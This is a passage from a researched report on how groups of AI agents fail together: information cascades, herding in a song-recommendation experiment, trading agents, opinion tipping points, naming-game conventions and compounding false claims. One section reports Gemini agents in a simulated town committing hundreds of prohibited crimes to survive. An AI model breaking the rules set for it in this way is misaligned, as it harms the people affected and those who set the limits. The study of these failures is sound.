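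Software maintainers face a similar drain on their time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used data-transfer program, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's security reports looked like worthless AI output and only about 5% identified real vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person security team, often for half an hour or more. In January 2026 he announced that curl would stop paying rewards for reports, partly to remove the incentive to send bad ones. Stenberg's complaint was mainly about people who used AI to find or write up supposed flaws, not agents acting on their own.

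Autonomous agents could add to this workload even if their reports were accurate, because someone still has to check and fix each vulnerability. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 that a separate AI arbiter accepted as new and valid, about 18 per project.

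## How information cascades form, among people and among agents

Copies of one model often fail together because they make the same errors. Agents with unrelated errors can also fail together if they act one after another and see what earlier agents chose. This happens in an information cascade, where an agent that copies earlier choices reveals nothing about its own evidence, so the next agent is in the same position and copies too.

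Information cascades can form among people waiting for a transplant. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which patients refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused. A refusal gives the next patient a reason to suspect the kidney, and ten refusals look like ten separate reasons even if nine of those patients only copied the first.

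### The model, agent by agent

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explained such behaviour without assuming that anyone is irrational or likes to conform. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year.

Suppose a long line of agents take turns choosing between supplier A and supplier B, each for its own client. Only one supplier is reliable, and at the start each is equally likely to be that one. Each agent runs a private test that identifies the reliable supplier 70% of the time, and the tests err independently. Each agent can see all the earlier choices but none of the earlier test results, and its only goal is to choose the reliable supplier.

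The agents weigh evidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information. Here a test for A and a test for B cancel out, so only the difference between the two counts matters. If tests for A outnumber tests for B by *k*, the odds on A are (0.7/0.3)^*k* to 1. A is 70% likely with a lead of one test, 84.5% likely with a lead of two, and 92.7% likely with a lead of three.

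An agent also needs a rule for ties. Suppose it then follows its own test, as in Arghal, He and colleagues (2025), *Steering the Herd*. The choices unfold like this:

- **The first agent** has only its own test and follows it, so everyone can infer the result.
- **The second agent** also ends up following its own test. If that test agrees with the first agent's choice, there is nothing to decide, and if it disagrees, the evidence is tied. Its choice therefore reveals its test too.
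- **The third agent** starts afresh if the first two chose differently, because their tests cancel out. But if both chose A, it should choose A whatever its own test shows. Even with a test for B, the evidence is two to one for A, which is still 70% likely to be reliable.
- **The fourth agent** knows that the third would have chosen A in any case, and so learns nothing from that choice. It has the same two revealed tests and one of its own, so it also chooses A, and so does every agent after it.

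Once one supplier leads by two, every later agent copies the majority. In each pair of agents, both tests are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09. The tests disagree with probability 0.42, in which case the next pair starts from a tie. The herd therefore settles on the wrong supplier with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%.

Cascades start quickly. The chance that ten agents choose without starting one is 0.42^5, or about 1.3%, and on average only 3.4 agents reveal their test results before the copying begins. The 1992 paper used a different rule, in which an agent tosses a coin to break a tie. The herd is then wrong about 25% of the time, because two matching choices may rest on one test and a coin toss that happened to agree with it.

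### Why more agents don't help

If the agents instead chose simultaneously and then took a majority vote, every test would count. The table compares the two procedures.

| Number of agents | Chance that the last agent in the sequence is wrong | Chance that a majority vote is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 16.3% |
| 21 | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| 101 | 15.5% | 0.001% |

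The figures for three agents are equal because the third agent in the sequence effectively takes a majority vote of three tests. Later agents hardly improve on this, and a sequence of a million agents is barely more reliable than a majority vote of five.

The agents still do better by copying than by working alone, since each agent alone would be wrong 30% of the time. They do badly only compared with what the group could have known. The table overstates the benefit of voting because it assumes that the agents' errors are independent. As the previous section showed, language models' errors overlap heavily, so a hundred real models would gain far less from a vote.

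Each agent in the sequence reasons well. An agent that sees A leading by two but follows its own test result for B will be wrong 70% of the time. The agents all want to identify the reliable supplier, so their interests don't conflict, and more careful reasoning would lead them to the same choices. The failure is structural by the definition used throughout this report.

The cause is again an externality. When an agent acts on its own test, it gives useful information to every agent behind it, but that information doesn't help its own client. If the first 21 agents in a line of 1,000 all followed their own tests and the rest copied the majority, about 32 agents would choose wrongly on average, compared with 156 in the ordinary sequence. But any of the 21 that saw earlier choices leading by two against its own test would serve its client worse by following the test. As with the safety checks,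 only agents that gave enough weight to other agents' clients would follow their tests anyway.

The same result is possible without sacrificing any principle if early agents can't see one another's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a group may do better if it hides the first choices until enough people have chosen.

### Better-informed leaders and fragile herds

A slightly better-informed agent can make the group worse off by going first. Suppose the first agent's test is right 71% of the time, the others' tests are right 70% of the time, and everyone knows it. If the second agent's test disagrees with the first's, the second agent no longer has a tie to break, so it copies the first agent, whose test is more accurate. Every later agent copies too, so the group's choice depends on a single test and is wrong 29% of the time instead of 16%.

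An information cascade could easily arise when weaker models see the output of a stronger one. Courts have long faced a similar problem, because junior judges may defer to senior ones. According to the Talmud, judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, and Bikhchandani and colleagues report that US Navy courts use a similar voting order today.

Cascades also depend on how little a choice reveals. An agent picks A whether it is 70% or 93% sure. If agents announced their exact probabilities instead, each agent's own test would shift its number, and later agents could work out the test result. According to the 2021 survey, cascades can't form where every change in an agent's evidence changes its action at least slightly. Banerjee's model shows that a wide range of possible actions isn't enough to prevent them. In it, people can choose any number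 between 0 and 1, but only the exact right number earns anything. Moving slightly away from a predecessor's choice gives up the chance that the predecessor was right, so people copy exactly.

A cascade is easy to overturn, even when it is large. After a million agents have chosen A, the public evidence still favours A by only two tests. If someone publishes one more test that favours B, the lead falls to one, and the next agent has reason to follow its own test again. Conformity under the pressure of a visible majority is different, because it tends to grow stronger as the majority grows.

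Public information can therefore help a lot even if it arrives rarely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often a line of 1,000 people ends up in the correct cascade when their private signals are right 75% of the time. Without public information, this happens 81% of the time. With an average of one public signal over the whole sequence, it rises to 86%, and with ten it rises to 98%, although each public signal is no more accurate than a private one.

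But fragility also makes groups change course too often. In another example in the 2021 survey, there is a 10% chance that the right answer is redrawn at random after the hundredth person has chosen. Half of the redraws give the same answer, so the right answer changes only 5% of the time. But the possibility of a change is enough to make the next person rely on private evidence again, and the group reverses its behaviour more than 9% of the time.

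### Music Lab

A hit song may be popular because it is good or because early listeners happened to like it, so testing the theory on people requires repeating the process with the same songs. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this in an experiment known as Music Lab by creating parallel online music markets. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and reanalyses the data.

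Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download those they liked. In one "independent world", they couldn't see other people's choices. In each of eight "influence worlds", they saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with zero downloads and developed separately. Salganik and his co-authors ran the experiment twice. The influence worlds displayed the songs in a random arrangement the first time and listed them by number of downloads the second time.

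Success was more unequal and harder to predict in the influence worlds, especially when the most downloaded songs were listed first. A song with little appeal in the independent world could become a hit if it got an early lead. But as downloads accumulated, songs' popularity moved closer to what it was in the independent world.

Unlike the supplier example, Music Lab has no objectively correct choice. The independent world shows which songs participants like when nobody influences them, but not which songs are good.

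### 168,480 agents and 48 songs

Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt Music Lab for language models. They generated 48 new songs with the music program Suno, so that no model could know them or their popularity from training, and used only the titles and lyrics. Each agent received an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. The agent looked at all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one to others.

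The researchers tested 13 models, never mixing models within a population. Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and sixteen influence worlds of 720 agents each, for a total of 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 overall. In the influence worlds, agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, both when choosing titles and when judging lyrics. In eight of these worlds ("weak influence"), the titles appeared in a new random order for each agent. In the other eight ("strong influence"), they appeared in order of popularity. The agents acted in turn and never exchanged messages.

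Hashemi and colleagues relied mainly on two measures, which capture different things:

- **Divergence** is the distance between the recommendations in an influence world and those in the independent world. It is zero if every song has the same share of recommendations in both. It becomes large when songs that few agents chose independently turn into hits. The formula takes the ratio of each song's two shares and averages the logarithm of that ratio, giving more weight to songs that were popular in the influence world.
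- **Unpredictability** is the distance between influence worlds that started out the same. The researchers took the difference between a song's shares in two such worlds and averaged it over all pairs of worlds and all songs.

If agents in every world turned the same unlikely song into a hit, divergence would be high but unpredictability would be zero.

Both measures rose in all 13 models when agents could see the counts. Averaged over the models, divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The multiple is lower under strong influence because people herded much more when the list followed popularity. Divergence among agents was also greater under strong influence in 12 of the 13 models.

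Unpredictability can be expressed as the share of recommendations that would have to go to other songs for one world to match another. Under strong influence, this share was about 57% between worlds running on the same model. It was only about 7% between two random halves of an independent world. The agents' independent tastes were therefore very stable, and testing the agents separately would not have shown how arbitrary their joint choices would be.

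### The first thirty agents

To see how much early choices mattered, Hashemi and colleagues compared two predictors of a song's popularity in an influence world: its share in the independent world and its share among the first 30 agents. The table gives the correlations for people and for four of the models. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

| Population | Independent share, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Independent share, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
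|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Agents with similar tastes would agree even without copying, so a high correlation with the first 30 agents does not prove that later agents copied them. Similar tastes could largely explain GPT-5's figures. The two Gemma models provide clearer evidence of copying, since later agents closely followed the first 30 and gave little weight to what they would have chosen independently. In Gemma 3 4B's worlds, the first 30 agents practically determined the ranking for the other 690.

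People chose differently when the songs were not ordered by popularity. The first 30 participants' choices then predicted later downloads much less well than independent taste did.

### Herds that don't correct themselves

Agents differed most sharply from people in how their choices changed over time. Hashemi and colleagues split each influence world's history in half and checked whether new choices were closer to the independent ranking in the second half than in the first. People's choices were closer in 15 of 16 worlds. Their average correlation with the independent ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence.

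The agents corrected themselves far less reliably. In some models and worlds they moved towards the independent ranking and in others away from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The researchers acknowledge that the agents might still have corrected themselves in sequences longer than 720 agents.

More capable models herded less. The researchers ranked the models by a general index of performance in coding, science and other tasks. The correlation between this rank and a model's rank on divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. With only 13 models, the weaker correlation is borderline and could be due to chance. Under strong influence, models that reason before answering diverged less than a third as far as the others. GPT-5 was close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people. But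 less herding didn't guarantee that a model's herds corrected themselves.

Some of this herding must come from flaws in individual models. One model herded eight times as much as another with the same songs, instructions and rules, so the situation alone cannot explain the difference. But even the best models moved away from their independent choices, and ideal agents would still influence one another somewhat. An agent recommending songs to other people has some reason to look at what others recommended, and an agent that can read only four sets of lyrics needs some way to choose which ones to read.

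This limit on attention is a mechanism that the supplier example lacks. An agent can recommend only songs whose lyrics it has read, so popularity helps a song first to get read and then to get recommended. When the researchers let agents read 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, with a drop in every model. Making the models' output less random did not reduce herding.

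The comparison with people is rough. People heard music by real bands, chose how many songs to sample, and downloaded songs for themselves, whereas the agents read lyrics, always sampled four songs, and made recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched experiment with people could rule out these differences as the explanation for the gap between people and agents. Another known difference probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. People tend to pick whatever is near the top of a list and most of the models do not, so some of the human herding under strong influence may have been a response to position rather than popularity.

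The populations were also unusually uniform, since all the agents in each one ran on the same model. Agents got no reward for accuracy and couldn't argue with one another. The researchers expect newer models to be less susceptible in simple tasks like this one, but warn that harder tasks, social pressure or rewards for agreement could make them more susceptible.

### Traders that ignore the crowd

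In a trading experiment, language models herded less than people and sometimes less than they should have. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a laboratory study of 32 finance professionals in London, with four language models as participants: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

Eight traders deal in an asset worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader can buy one unit, sell one or do nothing. A private signal, white for good news and blue for bad, is right 70% of the time. In each period, all the traders state what they would do after a white signal and after a blue one. A computer then picks one trader and a signal, carries out the corresponding trade and announces it to everyone.

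The signals work the same way as the supplier tests, but the asset also has a price, which can remove the reason to copy. The price starts at 50, rises to 70 if one trader buys, and rises to about 84.5 if a second buys. These prices are 100 times the corresponding probabilities in the supplier example, because the price reflects everything the purchases revealed. A third trader with a blue signal values the asset at only 70, so they should sell. Each trader should therefore follow their own signal, and no cascade should start.

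If the price stays fixed at 50, the situation becomes the cascade model again. After two purchases, a trader with a blue signal still values the asset at 70 and can buy it for 50, so copying is right. Hansen and Lee tested both versions, plus an intermediate one in which the price adjusts very slowly because the traders may not have any news. Copying can also be right in that version.

With the fully adjusting price, the models followed their signals in both directions in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. They ignored their signals less than a third as often as the professionals did. In the slowly adjusting market, they followed their signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. The Federal Reserve paper calls this behaviour "rational" and suggests that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

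However, the models never copied in the slowly adjusting market, even though copying would have been more profitable in over a third of decisions. With the price fixed at 50, copying would have been better in about a third of decisions, but the models followed their own signals more than 99% of the time. By Bayes' rule, not copying in these cases was a mistake. For example, a trader with a blue signal who sees two purchases should buy, and will lose money 70% of the time by selling.

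Hansen and Lee asked the models for their reasons and used Claude 3.7 to classify the answers. In nearly two thirds of decisions, the agent had worked out the asset's value from its own signal alone. In one session, after a run of sales had driven the price down to 15.52, an agent with a blue signal still wanted to buy. It argued that the asset was worth 30, which is what the signal would imply if nobody had traded.

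So the traders had the opposite flaw to the song agents, because they gave other agents' choices too little weight. This is also an individual flaw that stays hidden when an agent trades alone, since there is no history to ignore. Unlike a cascade, it mainly harms the flawed agent's own client. When every agent acts on its own signal, each trade adds information to the record, and anyone who reads the record properly can eventually learn the asset's value.

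In another version of the experiment, Hansen and Lee partly corrected the flaw by telling the agents when theory favours copying. With a fixed price, copying was then best in 51% of decisions, and the agents rightly copied in 44%. In the slowly adjusting market, their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. But the agents also sometimes copied when they should not have.

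Changing the colours of the signals disrupted the models' decisions more than the crowd did. When red meant good news and green meant bad news, Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way every time, although the instructions explained the colours. Llama 3 began to buy on both signals, and Claude 3.7 was unaffected. In a market full of Claude 3.5 agents, all of them would have made the same mistake without copying anyone. Observers would have had trouble distinguishing this from herding, because the trades look the same.

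### Why the two experiments disagree

The price explains only part of the difference between the traders and the song agents. Traders had a reason not to copy when the price adjusted fully, but they also refused to copy when it was fixed.

The form of the evidence probably mattered more. Each trader was told how accurate its signal was and which two values the asset could have, so it could calculate an answer in one line. It was also instructed to say what it would do after each signal, which suggests that the signal should affect its decision. The song agents had to find four songs among 48 titles, and the only figure they had was the recommendation count next to each title.

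The traders also saw at most seven earlier trades, while a song agent late in the sequence saw the accumulated recommendations of hundreds of others. The traders' payoffs depended on being right, whereas a song agent gained or lost nothing by its choice.

The two studies have no model in common, so differences between models may also explain some of the gap. Hashemi and colleagues found that weaker models herd more, but the trading study used mostly older models and found less herding, so capability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's general score to predict whether agents will herd. The test has to present other agents' choices in the same form and number that the agents will see in use.

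## Conformity and tipping points in groups of agents

An agent in an information cascade copies others because it treats their choices as evidence, and it should stop when better evidence arrives. Agents can also adopt a view simply because most others hold it. A population can then keep a view that nearly all its members would reject if they chose alone.

Suppose a hundred agents all prefer view A but give in to any majority of more than three quarters. If 60 of them start out supporting B, that majority is too small to sway anyone, and all hundred return to A. If 90 start out supporting B, the other ten give in, and everyone supports B from then on. The agents have the same preferences in both cases, so testing them one by one could not distinguish the two populations.

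### Nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions

Real language models don't switch at a sharp threshold, so *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* measured how they respond to majorities of different sizes.

In the basic set-up, 50 agents running on the same model each support one of two opposing opinions, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels. At each step, one agent picked at random sees a shuffled list of the other 49 and the opinion each supports, and must reply with the one it wants to support. It gets no arguments, facts or reward for agreeing. It also has no memory and isn't shown its own previous opinion. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini and open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, on 100 pairs of opinions, with topics ranging from immigration policy to pizza versus pasta.

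With Google's Gemma 3 27B, the initial split of opinion could decide the outcome. In one case, agents chose between classifying people by the gender they identify with and classifying them by biological sex. When the agents started evenly split, they consistently came to support self-identification. When 70% started in favor of biological sex, some runs returned to supporting self-identification and others moved to almost complete support for biological sex. When 90% did, virtually every run ended in favor of biological sex.

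Neither the model nor the topic alone was enough to produce this. On energy, Gemma's agents came to support renewables from every starting point. Agents running a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, always moved towards self-identification on the gender question.

### Two forces and one curve

Two forces account for these results: the pull of the majority and the model's own bias. Let *m* be the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, so that *m* is 0 in an evenly split group and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. For almost all models and opinions, the chance that an agent picks the first opinion closely followed the formula

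P(*m*) = ½{1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]}

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their bias towards the first opinion. If *β* is zero, agents choose at random. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up both with one another and with an outside magnetic field.

As an illustration, let *β* be 3 and *h* be 1/3. The agents then respond as follows.

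| Agents now supporting the preferred opinion | Chance that the next agent picks it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 70% | 99% |

When 30% of agents hold the preferred opinion, agents pick it 40% of the time, so support grows. At 20% support, they pick it only 17% of the time, so support shrinks. The tipping point is about 23.5%. A population that starts above it becomes almost unanimous for the preferred opinion. One that starts below it settles with about 98% of its agents holding the other opinion, although 88% of the same agents would pick the preferred opinion in an evenly split group.

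Support stops changing when the agents' choices reproduce the majority they see, which happens when *m* = tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]. Here the equation has three solutions, at *m* = 0.999, −0.53 and −0.95. The middle one is the tipping point. A population above it moves towards 0.999, and one below it moves towards −0.95.

A population can get trapped on the side it disfavours only if *β* is above 1 and the bias is small enough. The largest bias that still allows a trap is √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) arctanh √(1 − 1/*β*). When *β* is 3, this is 0.43, and agents with that bias pick their preferred opinion 93% of the time in an evenly split group. The corresponding figure is 74% when *β* is 2 and about 99% when *β* is 4. So agents that follow majorities closely can get stuck even on questions where they lean heavily one way.

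The researchers checked this boundary by testing 20 random pairs of opinions on each model, ten times per pair, with 95% of the agents starting on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly separated the pairs where populations stayed on that side from those where they recovered. Traps were possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Google's Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

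### Tipping a population for good

A temporary push can move a population into a trap. The researchers added "stubborn" agents, which never change their opinion, and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents moved a population of 50 ordinary Gemma agents towards biological sex, and the population stayed there after the stubborn agents were removed. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, because that question has no trap.

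The researchers also raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents step by step. With the same number of stubborn agents, a population could hold either opinion, depending on which side the earlier stubborn agents had taken. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. The agents had no memory, but the influence of the earlier stubborn agents persisted in the current majority opinion.

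The response curve also predicts how many stubborn agents it takes to tip a population, because ordinary agents respond to everyone they see, stubborn or not. In the example above, a population that holds its preferred opinion tips when there are about 78 stubborn agents for every 100 ordinary ones. Once the population is stuck on the other opinion, about 6 per 100 are enough to bring it back. The predictions closely matched the tipping points observed across models and opinions.

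They report that in some cases fewer than 10% stubborn agents are enough to tip a population. By the formula, a population should tip this easily from its preferred view only when its bias is weak and its conformity moderate. With no bias, the threshold rises from about 10 stubborn agents per 100 ordinary ones at a *β* of 1.5 to 32 at a *β* of 3, so stronger conformity makes the existing view harder to displace, even when that view is a good one.

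The number of stubborn agents matters only insofar as it changes what the other agents see. A small group that posts far more than everyone else can look like a majority and, according to the paper, could then tip a population.

### What "aligned" means here

In these experiments, the "aligned" opinion is the one that a population adopts from an even split, even when the choice is between cats and dogs, so the results are weaker evidence of harm than the word "aligned" suggests. The experiments also measured bias in agents that saw a list of other agents' opinions. The 88% in the example therefore describes an agent that sees an evenly split group, and an agent that sees no other opinions might answer differently.

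The set-up also makes conformity easy, because an agent with no memory, no facts and no record of its own earlier opinion has little besides the list to base its answer on. The researchers found the same S-shaped response with all five wordings of the instructions they tried, but the values of *β* and *h* shifted, so some pairs of opinions might allow a trap under one wording and not under another. Every population consisted of copies of one model. The models were fairly small and answered with reasoning switched off or at its minimum.

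Larger models tended to follow the majority more closely than smaller ones from the same family, although the difference was pronounced in only one of the three families. In Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment, by contrast, more capable models herded less. The difference in tasks may explain this, since song agents had lyrics to judge and opinion agents had only the list. When groups of opinion agents grew from 50 to as many as 500, conformity stayed about the same or rose slightly, and the groups showed less bias of their own.

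If a developer wants an agent to keep its trained view, this conformity is a hidden flaw in the individual agent, since the same agents would keep that view if they followed majorities less. A tester can find the flaw with a single agent by showing it made-up lists with different majorities, plotting its answers and working out from the curve whether a group of its copies could get trapped.

### The naming game

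Agents are right to follow one another when their only aim is to agree, as when choosing which side of the road to drive on. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used an established experiment called the naming game to study how agents settle such questions.

In each step, two randomly chosen agents from a population of 24 meet, and each picks a letter from a list of ten without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if they pick the same letter and lose 50 if they don't. Agents see the choices and scores from their last five meetings. Their instructions describe a two-player game and never mention a wider population, so nothing rewards agreement across the whole group.

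The agents still agreed on a letter. Populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 did so by the fifteenth round, while those running on the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents, or with up to 26 letters to choose from, also reached agreement.

Some letters won much more often than others, whereas interchangeable letters should have won equally often. When the list was the whole alphabet, this happened because single agents overwhelmingly picked "A" before they had met anyone. With the ten-letter list, which left out "A", Claude and Llama 2 agents showed no detectable preference in their first choice, but their populations still favoured particular letters.

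Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause by cutting the list to two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 trials with an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, too close to half to count as a preference. Choices were still balanced in an agent's second meeting, but by the third, agents chose M 56.3% of the time. M then spread because an agent that encounters a letter more often has more successes with it.

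The imbalance comes from how the model reacts to its history. Agents that had failed twice, picking Q and then M, chose M next in 55% of cases. If the model treated the two letters alike, agents that had failed twice picking M and then Q would have chosen M in 45% of cases, but they chose it in 85%.

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because it appears only through interaction. But each step is the behaviour of a single agent with a particular history, so testing one agent will reveal the bias if the test supplies the right memories, but not if the agent's memory is empty.

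The researchers also tested how easily a minority could overturn a convention. They started with populations that had long agreed on one letter, then added committed agents that always picked the other. In earlier experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough. For language models, the threshold ranged from 2%, a single agent in a population of 48, to 67%. The threshold depended on the model and on which letter was in place, since a letter that the population favoured was harder to displace. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the letter they favoured less without any committed agents.

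A population's resistance to change therefore depends on which word it uses now and which word would replace it. In a later study with a larger set of words, *Indirect tipping* (2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues found that committed agents making up 3% of one population could move it from one word to another, while the reverse change took more than 63%.

### How the group's size changes its bias

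Agreeing on a letter harms no one, but the same process could settle on words that matter to people. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-word game with eleven pairs such as "man" and "woman", using GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (a Qwen model).

Querying a model for each of thousands of agents would have cost too much, so the researchers measured how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history. With two words and a memory of five meetings, there are 1,365 histories, including the empty one. The simulated agents then drew their choices from a table of these probabilities. In smaller populations, the results agreed closely with those from agents that queried the model directly.

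Interaction sometimes amplified a preference that individual agents already had, sometimes created one among agents that had started out neutral, and sometimes reversed one. In one reversal, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended towards "gay". The standard mathematical model of the naming game, in which an agent's bias stays the same whatever it remembers, can produce only the amplification.

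The outcome also became more predictable as the group grew. The table shows how often GPT-4o populations that reached agreement settled on "African" when the alternative was "White". A single agent with an empty memory was neutral between the two.

| Agents in the population | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few lucky early matches can lead the group to settle on either word. In a large group, luck averages out, and a slight but consistent bias toward one word decides the result. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 51% of the time has a 51.5% chance of giving a majority of heads in three tosses, but about a 98% chance in 10,001 tosses.

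The population size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Two Llama agents were enough for "short" and "tall", whereas QwQ populations choosing between "Black" and "White" could still settle on either word with nearly 10,000 agents. Some large Llama populations never reached agreement when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

A developer therefore can't safely extrapolate from a small trial, as Willis and colleagues also found with shared resources. In the naming game, however, the table of individual responses is enough to predict what a large group will do. Flint and colleagues used it to derive equations that correctly predict whether a very large population will agree on a word and, if so, which one.

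Populations of different models can also settle on opposite choices. When the options were "her" and "his", individual agents had nearly the same preferences across all four models, but QwQ and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his". Nobody has yet worked out what populations that mix models would do.

Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" in their title to mean a gap between what single agents prefer and what the group chooses, not a conflict with human values, and they take no position on which word the group should choose. Their agents pick words outside any sentence or task, so a group writing job advertisements, for example, might show quite different biases. When agents gave short reasons for their choices, bias again grew with group size, but the researchers have not established whether reversals also occur in that version.

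### Have the models read about this game?

The naming game is decades old, so research on it may be in a language model's training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that agents that reproduce published results from this data would look just like agents that develop their own convention.

To test this, the researchers gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked whether it resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, could say how the game would converge.

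Barrie and Törnberg also object to a rule in the simulation's code. After a match, agents cut their list of words to the one that matched, which makes further matches on that word more likely. They therefore consider it trivial that the agents go on to choose it.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the rule as a standard part of the game. They point out that it applies to pairs of agents and treats all words equally, so it doesn't explain why the whole population agrees or why certain words win.

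Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that the models did not reach agreement by recalling a known solution. When asked, every model they tested answered that it was playing with one other player, not a population. The best plan for two players is to stick to the first word that works. In a population, that plan would block agreement because different pairs would stick to different words, so the agents must have adapted to the partners they met.

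They also argue that recall of published research cannot explain the other results. The payoffs favour no word over another, so published research does not indicate which should win, and the winner differs from model to model. A player following the textbook strategy would keep to an established convention, but a committed minority could overturn one, and Llama 3.1 populations dropped their weaker letter without outside pressure.

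The reply is convincing about the bias and the tipping points, but less so about agreement itself. Agents that repeat a success and switch after a failure will often come to agree, however they learned that strategy, and the models have plainly learned that a match is worth repeating. The results therefore reveal little about how conventions arise among minds with no prior knowledge of them. They are more useful for predicting how deployed agents will behave, because those agents were trained on the same texts and recall can count as one of the causes. It would still be risky to assume that agents will behave the same way in a task they don't recognise as a coordination game. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing this with a new game, but admit that it is hard to design one that no model has seen and that is still informative about human behaviour.

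The same doubt applies to the opinion experiments, since the models' training data surely includes accounts of people giving in to majorities. This doesn't affect the measured curves, which describe how the models behave, whatever the cause.

### Rule-keeping in mixed company

Agents can pick up behavior, as well as words and opinions, from one another. *Emergence World*, a simulation by the company Emergence AI, placed ten agents at a time in a virtual town for 15 days. They had to earn energy to survive, and the rules prohibited theft, assault and arson. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that a town of Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 recorded crimes and a town of Claude agents committed none.

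Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergence World* that one Claude agent had no violations in 1,826 actions among other Claude agents, but three in 4,122 actions in a town that mixed agents running on different models.

For that one agent, the difference could easily be chance. If three violations were distributed at random among its 5,948 actions, all three would occur in the mixed town about a third of the time. The company, which sells AI to businesses, ran the experiment itself and bases its comparisons on very few runs. Adrian Kosowski, the chief scientific officer of another AI company, warned in Live Science against reading too much into single runs.

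Even a reliable difference would not establish its cause. The agent may have copied its neighbours, as the opinion agents did. It may instead have retaliated, or run short of energy because others stole it, and in both of those cases it would have been responding to changed incentives rather than conforming. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing the agent other agents' crimes while protecting it from their effects, and repeating the run many times.

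## How false claims spread between agents that trust each other

Agents may do no harm by settling on the same letter or opinion, but a factual claim they agree on can be wrong. Agents that divide up a job have to take many claims on trust, because checking all of one another's work would mean doing it twice. The whole group can then come to treat one agent's mistake as fact.

Suppose several agents are researching a company for a client. One misreads a poor scan of an old newspaper and notes, with 60% confidence, that the company's factory "probably closed in 2019". A second agent summarises the note and drops the word "probably". A third reads both the note and the summary.

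Before reading the note and the summary, the third agent thinks a closure is as likely as not. If it expects tentative notes to be right 60% of the time and flat statements 80% of the time, the note gives odds of 1.5 to 1 and the summary gives odds of 4 to 1. Treating the two as independent, it multiplies the odds to get 6 to 1 and becomes 86% confident. If it then reports the closure as a fact, a fourth agent that reads all three documents will arrive at 24 to 1, or 96%, even though all three rest on the same bad scan.

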